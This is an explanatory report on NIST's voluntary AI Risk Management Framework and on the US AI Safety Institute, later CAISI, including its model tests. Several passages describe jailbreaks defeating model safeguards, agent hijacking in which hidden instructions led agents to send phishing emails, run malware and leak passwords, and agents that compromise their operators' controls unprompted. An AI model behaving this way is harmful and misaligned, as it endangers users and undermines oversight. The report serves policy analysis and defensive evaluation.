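# NIST, the AI Risk Management Framework and the US AI safety institute: voluntary federal guidance on AI

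## 2020 to 2024: NIST writes a voluntary framework for AI risk

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. Much of its work is unrelated to AI, such as keeping official time, selling reference materials to laboratories and publishing guidance on computer security. Since 2023 NIST has also housed the two main federal instruments on AI safety. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to finding, measuring and handling the risks of AI systems. The US AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name twice, tests advanced models, mostly under agreements with the companies that build them. No company has to follow the guide or sign an agreement.

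Congress has asked NIST to develop measurements, standards and guidance, but NIST does not regulate AI companies. A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and Congress has not given NIST the power to license an AI model, order one off the market or fine its developer. The Food and Drug Administration, by comparison, can refuse to approve a drug, and a company that sells the drug anyway breaks the law.

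A company that ignores NIST's guidance does not breach a statutory duty, which is an obligation that a legislature sets by law and backs with a penalty or another remedy. Any consequence has to come from somewhere else. A customer can write the guidance into a contract, a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a state legislature can refer to it in a law, as some have. Some of NIST's computer security standards bind federal agencies because a separate law requires the agencies to follow them. No such federal law requires private developers to follow the AI RMF.

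### Congress asks for a framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence authorisation law, Congress directed NIST to produce a framework for AI risk. NIST describes the resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, and as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic".

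NIST began work on the framework with a formal request for information, then held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. According to *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page at NIST's online resource centre, the work took 18 months and more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

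The AI RMF was always likely to be general, because so many parties had to accept it and because hospitals, banks and model developers were all supposed to be able to use it. Most criticisms of the framework and most arguments in its favor come back to that generality.

### Seven characteristics and four functions

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It is safe, meaning that under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. It is secure and resilient, so it withstands attacks and recovers from them. It is accountable and transparent, which requires that people can get information about the system and its outputs. It is explainable and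 interpretable, so people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means. The last two characteristics are privacy protection and fairness, "with harmful bias managed".

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and warns that the characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and the lower accuracy may affect fairness. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret. The agency offers no rule for settling such conflicts. NIST writes that analysis can show that a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake in the setting.

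The working part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, sorts risk management into four functions, each divided into categories and then subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture of attention to risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out a system's purpose, setting and likely effects | 5 | 18 |
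| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and responds when something goes wrong | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. Each subcategory describes an outcome and usually leaves the method open. The category Measure 2, for instance, has thirteen subcategories on evaluating AI systems for the trustworthy characteristics. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation regularly evaluates its system for safety risks and shows that the system can fail safely and that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST publishes more concrete suggestions in an online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, which is also voluntary.

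Organisations can also write "profiles", which apply the framework to a particular use, such as hiring. A company might describe how it handles AI risk now in one profile and how it wants to handle it in another, then plan how to close the gap.

NIST states that the Core is not a checklist. An organisation may adopt all 72 subcategories or choose among them according to its resources and needs. This makes the framework usable for a small firm, but a company's statement that it uses the AI RMF conveys little, because it could be true whether the company has adopted five subcategories or all of them.

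### How much risk to accept

The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk that an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. This is the largest matter that NIST leaves to the user. Organisations should follow the laws and sector rules that already apply to them, and where there are none they should "define reasonable risk tolerance". Under Map 1.5, they write the tolerance down, and under Measure 2.6 they check the system against it, so a developer with no outside rule to follow checks its product against a limit that it chose.

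NIST had a decent reason not to set a risk tolerance, since no single number could suit both a film recommender and a system that reads X-rays, and it had neither the authority nor the evidence to set one for each. In medicine or banking, existing regulation supplies much of what the framework leaves out. Developers of general-purpose models had far less to draw on in January 2023, so the gap was largest for the systems that later became the main concern of AI safety policy. NIST conceded something similar when it wrote that such a framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings if people still cannot work out how to specify a risk tolerance.

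In the framework, NIST advises organisations to stop both developing and releasing a system that presents unacceptable risk, "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present. As written, this is strong advice, since it covers development as well as release and a catastrophic risk need only be present. But NIST provides no test for deciding whether such a risk is present, and names nobody outside the company to apply one. The decision to stop is left to the people with the most to lose from it. NIST acknowledged that risk management needs accountability, culture and incentives inside an organisation, and that using the AI RMF alone will not create them.

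### The Generative AI Profile

ChatGPT appeared two months before version 1.0, too late to shape it much. In July 2024, NIST covered systems that produce text, images and other content more fully in a companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, required NIST to write this Generative AI Profile.

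The Profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- easier access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- confabulation, the confident production of false content
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, or undesirable sameness in outputs
- unhealthy arrangements between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement
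- damage to information integrity, including disinformation campaigns
- threats to information security, including easier hacking
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- untraceable or badly vetted components from third parties

NIST limited the list to risks for which it saw empirical evidence at the time and left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. The list therefore has no separate entry for a model that escapes its developer's control.

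Tables of 212 suggested actions follow the risks, with 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each action has an identifier that ties it to the AI RMF. GV-1.3-003, for example, is the third suggested action under the subcategory Govern 1.3. Each action also has tags for the risks it addresses, so a company worried about weapons can find the thirty or so actions tagged CBRN.

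The 212 actions fall under 49 of the 72 subcategories. NIST said the others were missing because the public working group that helped write the Profile focused on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and that it might add them later. The missing subcategories include two important ones, Map 1.5, where an organisation sets its risk tolerance, and Manage 1.1, where it decides whether development or deployment should go ahead.

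### One risk through all four functions

A company about to train a new large language model might use the Profile to deal with the risk that the model will help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

Its work under Govern starts before training. The company writes a plan for testing the model periodically for CBRN and hacking capabilities, and a policy for responding to the results (GV-1.3-003). It sets minimum thresholds that the model must meet before release (GV-1.3-002) and plans how to halt development or deployment if the risk proves unacceptable (GV-1.3-007). Under Map, it identifies and documents foreseeable illegal uses that exceed its risk tolerance (MP-1.1-004), which would presumably include an attempt to produce a nerve agent.

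Once the company has a model to test, it turns to Measure. It verifies that the model properly handles requests that could lead to weapons creation (MS-2.6-006) and regularly evaluates whether users can get around the safeguards (MS-2.6-007). Under Manage, it takes "reasonable measures" to review the training data for CBRN information and removes it where appropriate (MG-3.1-004). It monitors the model after release (MG-4.1-002). If a pre-trained model it builds on performs outside the limits it has defined, the company retrains or withdraws that model, using its own risk tolerance to decide what is acceptable (MG-3.2-009).

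A conscientious company could build a serious safety programme from this guidance. It could have biologists spend weeks attacking the safeguards, decide in advance what result would stop the release, and give someone outside the product team the authority to stop it. The Profile suggests some similar measures, including both internal and external evaluation (GV-1.2-002) and protection for whistleblowers (GV-2.1-005).

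Another company could tick off the same steps with very little effort. Its test plan might consist of a hundred blunt requests for weapons recipes, with a pass mark of 90 refusals. It might check the safeguards by spending an afternoon trying some well-known tricks. Its plan for a halt might refer to "unacceptable risk" without defining it. The Profile doesn't set the number of test questions, the skill of the testers or the pass mark. NIST does suggest sharing test results (MS-2.3-003), but the recipients it mentions are people such as those who approve the release, who may all work for the company. The company could even leave out the external evaluation and still be using the document as NIST intended, because the actions are suggestions.

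NIST probably could not have set a good pass mark in 2024. It described the science of AI measurement and safety as "generally immature" and warned that the available tests might not match the conditions in which people use a model. It also cited research in which the language models of the time gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offers, but it advised continued assessment.

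A company would need a sound way to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system's help. NIST put out a draft on the subject more than two years later, on 24 November 2026, and invited comments until 22 February. In the title of the notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), SI stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 made that the US government's official term for AI in general, so it does not mean AI beyond human ability.

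### Adoption and effect

It is easier to find evidence that organisations use the AI RMF than evidence that it helps them. By January 2025, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the State Department had published a risk management profile for AI and human rights, and the AI RMF was available in Japanese and Arabic. NIST's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, directs readers to examples of organisations that use the framework or build on it. These are signs of interest at home and abroad, but they do not show how many companies use the AI RMF, how many of its 72 subcategories a typical user takes up, or whether users do anything they would not have done anyway.

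It is even harder to establish whether the framework reduces harm, and in 2023 NIST postponed the question. It said that evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems, would be "part of future NIST activities". Meanwhile, it encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage risk. It also listed nine expected benefits, such as clearer documentation, explicit processes for deciding whether to deploy a system, and better sharing of information. All nine concern how an organisation works, so a company could gain every one of them without any change in the number of people its products harm.

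A convincing study would need to compare similar organisations with and without the framework, or the same ones before and after adoption, and count incidents consistently. Because adoption is voluntary, the companies that adopt the framework are likely to be the more careful ones already, so lower harm among them would not by itself show that the AI RMF had caused it.

### The revision

NIST designed the AI RMF as a "living document", with a formal review due by 2028, but politics brought the first revision forward. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 90 recommended federal actions. One was to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", which NIST now notes at the top of its *Executive Summary* of the framework.

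The clearest target in the 2023 text is Govern 3, a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Misinformation is more prominent in the Generative AI Profile, where it is part of the definition of the information integrity risk, but the instruction as NIST quotes it mentions only the framework. None of the named subjects affects the parts of the AI RMF that matter most for dangerous capabilities, so a revision that only carried out the instruction would leave risk tolerance, the advice on stopping and the lack of any outside check unchanged.

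On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a framework profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The note is an early step in developing the profile, which NIST says will guide operators towards specific risk management practices.

NIST's slides and web pages indicate that the January 2023 text was still current as December 2026 began, although some vendors' websites describe a published "AI RMF 2.0". In slides for an advisory committee dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among work still ahead. In June its main page had the notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in late August NIST's resource centre described a revised version as "in progress".

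NIST has issued other guidance while the revision is pending. On 9 November, NIST (2026) opened for comment a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with particular attention to agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. A month earlier, it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. This document covers a risk that the 2024 Profile did not list separately: an agent in training or testing that, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. It sets out ten practices, from technical controls and monitoring to shutting down the activity and verifying containment before the agent resumes work. All ten are voluntary, including the ninth, which is to notify the government.

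## 2023 to January 2025: the US AI Safety Institute under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has already given them. It cannot create new powers, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Biden mainly wanted NIST to produce more voluntary guidance. The order also required AI developers to report to the government, its one new obligation on them, but a part of the Commerce Department other than NIST collected the reports.

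### What the order required

NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, including the Generative AI Profile and a companion to its existing guidance on secure software. It also had to start work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, help provide test environments, and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. None of this bound developers, and *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (NIST, 2024) says only that "AI actors are encouraged" to use the results.

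Biden's executive order opened a way for some guidance to become binding later. It told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told agencies with authority over that infrastructure to then take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

The duty to report rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. A model's abilities cannot be known for certain before training, so the order used computing power as a proxy. Until the Commerce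 Department set other conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how it protected them from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Once NIST had written its red-teaming guidance, companies were to report results from tests based on it. They were only required to disclose this information, so a company could still release a model after reporting alarming results.

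### The rule that never became final

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email BIS every quarter if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up.

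BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It also noted that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was therefore aimed at the next generation of models and would have required very little work from their developers.

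Even so, the rule would have been a real change. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) pointed out that voluntary commitments let companies choose what to share and when. BIS would instead choose the questions, and a company that refused to answer could face civil or criminal penalties. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law and that BIS should not use it for peacetime reporting unrelated to defence production. Bullock thought this was a fair policy complaint but a weak legal argument, because the law defines national defence very broadly. The companies concerned did not oppose the idea. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could collect and how it could use it.

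Bullock expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (AGORA, 2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump took office in January.

### An institute without a statute

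The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The department set it up inside NIST to carry out Commerce's tasks under the order, above all evaluating the most advanced models. Congress had passed no law creating the institute or defining its powers. The institute worked under NIST's existing general authority to do research and publish guidance, so a later Commerce Secretary could rename it, redirect it or close it without asking Congress.

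Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, as the department announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined as head of AI safety in April 2024. When the institute tested OpenAI's o1 model, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking evaluations, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology evaluations.

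Congress's spending law for 2024 allowed up to $10 million for the institute, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called a strong down payment, according to Senate Democrats. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), NIST would take the $10 million from its own research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. At roughly $250,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The White House asked for a further $47.7 million for NIST's AI work in 2025, including the institute, but Congress had not passed a full-year budget when Biden left office.

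A consortium extended the institute's reach beyond what its budget allowed. NIST launched the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI developers, large companies that use AI, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. The members were to help write guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, security and the watermarking of AI-generated content.

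### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute needed a developer's permission to test a model before its public release. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and each company would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) to suggest safety improvements.

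Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The institute could not force a company to hand over a model, delay a release, or fix a problem the institute found, and it could not make other developers sign.

Why would a company agree to this? Access to government specialists, particularly those who know classified facts about weapons and hacking, is worth something to a developer. The politics of that summer may also have mattered. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the agreements amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed testing by the institute and said it was "important that this happens at the national level", in a statement that SC Media quoted.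 An agreement with a federal agency that cannot issue orders is an easier thing to live with than a state law, though that does not make the testing worthless. (The companies renegotiated the agreements in 2026.)

### The two joint tests

US AISI and UK AISI published joint evaluations under these arrangements of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both models have long been superseded, so the evaluations are now useful mainly for showing how the institutes worked and how much they could conclude.

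The institutes ran separate tests on hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards against harmful requests. In some tests the model only answered questions. In others it worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task, ran its proposed command in a sealed-off virtual computer, returned the output, and repeated the loop until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. On certain hacking tasks, UK AISI also had people step in when the model got stuck, to find out how much help it would need to finish.

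The testers compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an earlier version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and from the institutes' technical reports.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
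|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking tests, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Many of the gaps between models were tiny. Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model. On UK AISI's 14 harder "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, Sonnet solved five (36%) and the best comparison model solved four (29%). The o1 result on the US challenges is more interesting because o1 solved everything that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had. On the UK's apprentice tasks,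 o1's score is 36% in NIST's web summary but 46% in the technical report.

Scores from the two exercises are also hard to compare. In November, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on improving machine-learning models. A month later, Sonnet was one of the comparison models, but the best comparison score was 49%. Either the testers left Sonnet out of that part, or its score dropped by at least eight points, presumably because they had changed the setup.

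US AISI tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts at designing DNA-cloning procedures, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and interpreting scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and proteins when it had software tools for handling genetic sequences. The questions covered ordinary research and did not test knowledge of weapons. UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings for either model.

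The safeguard tests produced the clearest finding. US AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and they worked on Sonnet in most cases. UK AISI also routinely got past the safeguards, using public and private jailbreaks. NIST added that other models had the same weakness and that developers have further defences against misuse. Anthropic received the institutes' findings before it released the model on 22 October, and the findings became public four weeks later.

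In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They gave reasons to think that the tests understated what the model could do. They had access for a limited period, while users would have months to discover better techniques. They also spent much less on each task than it would cost to have a person do it, and more attempts might have produced more successes. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) added that they had tested a pre-release version that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release.

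### Draft guidance on misuse

US AISI's first guidance document was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), published as a draft on 26 July 2024. It is narrower than the Generative AI Profile because it covers only the deliberate use of a powerful model to cause harm. The draft set out seven objectives for developers: to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, make sure the risk is under control before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and be open about what they have done.

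A second draft, published on 15 January 2025, covered hacking and chemical and biological misuse in more detail. It also expanded the guidance on models whose weights anyone can download, and on companies other than the original developer, such as those that host a model or build products on it. The institute advised developers to consider marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people could already do without it. As in the AI RMF, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days later, while the second draft was still open for comment.

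### Congress and the revocation

In 2024, members of both parties tried to establish the institute in law. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would have authorised it at NIST, and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have set up a similar centre there under another name. Both bills kept the work voluntary and would not have let the institute block a release, but either would have made it much harder for a new administration to abolish it. Committees approved both bills, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber, and they expired with that Congress on 3 January 2025. Timing was probably a large part of the reason, since the committees finished only weeks before the election season, and voters then returned to power a party whose platform had promised to repeal Biden's order.

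President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. This immediately ended the instruction to collect reports from developers, which was the basis for the unfinished BIS rule. It also ended the plan to make AI guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure. The Defense Production Act remained law, so a president could still order a survey of AI companies, but no company had a standing duty to report.

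The voluntary work was harder to revoke. NIST had published the AI RMF before the order, under a 2020 statute, and needed no order to keep the Generative AI Profile available. Consortium members had signed research agreements with NIST that did not depend on the order. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed in place, although either company could have withdrawn. The institute kept its funding and remained part of NIST, but on 23 January Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy.

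## June 2025 to December 2026: the institute becomes CAISI and then CAISSI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. It stayed inside NIST. Because the institute still had no basis in statute, Lutnick could make the change without a vote in Congress.

### The new mission

Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, set out the earlier mission in May 2024, when she published a strategic vision for the institute. Its two principles were that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute was to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support institutions and coordination around it. Raimondo also wanted a global network of such institutes.

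The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for CAISI, none of which mentions safety. But CAISI would still do much of the same practical work, including signing voluntary agreements with developers, helping write voluntary standards and testing models with other agencies. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which US AISI had already covered in its tests or its draft guidance on misuse. The word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet seen in practice. One danger named in Biden's order, a model evading human control, was hard to demonstrate in 2025.

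The additions were mostly about other countries. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, check foreign AI for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and track its adoption. It would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This role is awkward for a testing body because foreign regulators might want to rely on its results.

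The White House added detail in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan. NIST's slides from March 2026 list the number of actions in the plan that name the agency as more than 25. NIST was to build and update evaluations for national security, develop the science of measuring AI, help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and write security standards for AI data centres with CAISI and others. It was also to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

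### Two readings of the change

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, described it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson thought lawmakers still needed to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

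Others saw a change of direction. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the renaming a further sign that the administration put innovation first. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved "from safety to secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick had promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, then said in the next sentence that CAISI would keep AI systems secure by national security standards.

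CAISI's later work offers some support to each side. By March 2026 it had five focus areas, and the first two were spreading AI through the American economy and shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), NIST promised to support industry-led standards for AI agents and to hold listening sessions on what keeps businesses from adopting them. NIST also renamed the institute's consortium and refocused it on "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National (2026), although its six task groups were to work on measurement and evaluation.

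But CAISI continued its testing. It chaired a taskforce on national security risks whose members included the NSA and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War. It also extended its work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. CAISI built a simulated office with thousands of realistic files, and then a system that generates attacks, keeps the most successful and varies them. Unlike a fixed list of known tricks, this measures how much work an attacker has to do. Carson was therefore right about the laboratory work, but the critics were right that its purpose had changed, which shows most clearly in the choice of which results to publish.

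### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Published | Model | Scope | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Behind the best US model on almost all of them |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine capability benchmarks | About eight months behind |
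| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Two hacking tests | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |
| 17 September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking | The best open-weight model at hacking |

For the first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

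Other findings had weaker support. The finding that DeepSeek costs more rests on a comparison with one American model, which was 35% cheaper at similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, but the published findings include no equivalent test for slant towards the United States. It was also strange for Lutnick, as head of the department, to introduce a measurement by announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

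The second DeepSeek evaluation is more careful. To combine its benchmarks, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put them on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

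The estimate of an eight-month lag depends on the choice of tasks. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, at 96% each. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own set in advance, which is good evidence that it did not pick tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It also keeps PortBench private, which stops developers from training on the answers but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. Unlike in 2025, CAISI found the Chinese model cheaper, on five of seven benchmarks, than the American model it chose for comparison. It published this result even though the finding did not suit the administration's message.

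By the summer the gap in hacking had narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model equal at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI ran its own tests and estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten agent tasks that involved building attacks on flawed software but weren't worded maliciously. Anyone who runs the model privately can also remove its refusals, so CAISI treated its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

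CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with UK AISI, by then called the AI Security Institute. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a flawed version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and has it try to build the most powerful attack it can. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

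The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the one success shows that the model can attack small, badly protected systems once someone has given it access. The institutes published their results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which gave defenders a little warning, but neither institute could delay the release.

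Less than two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports Anthropic's own tests, which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in the comparison, but its findings are broadly consistent with CAISI's earlier results. CAISI can do little about foreign open-weight models beyond describing the danger, usually after release.

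### What is public about American models

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their 2024 agreements in 2026, so five large American developers had voluntary testing agreements.

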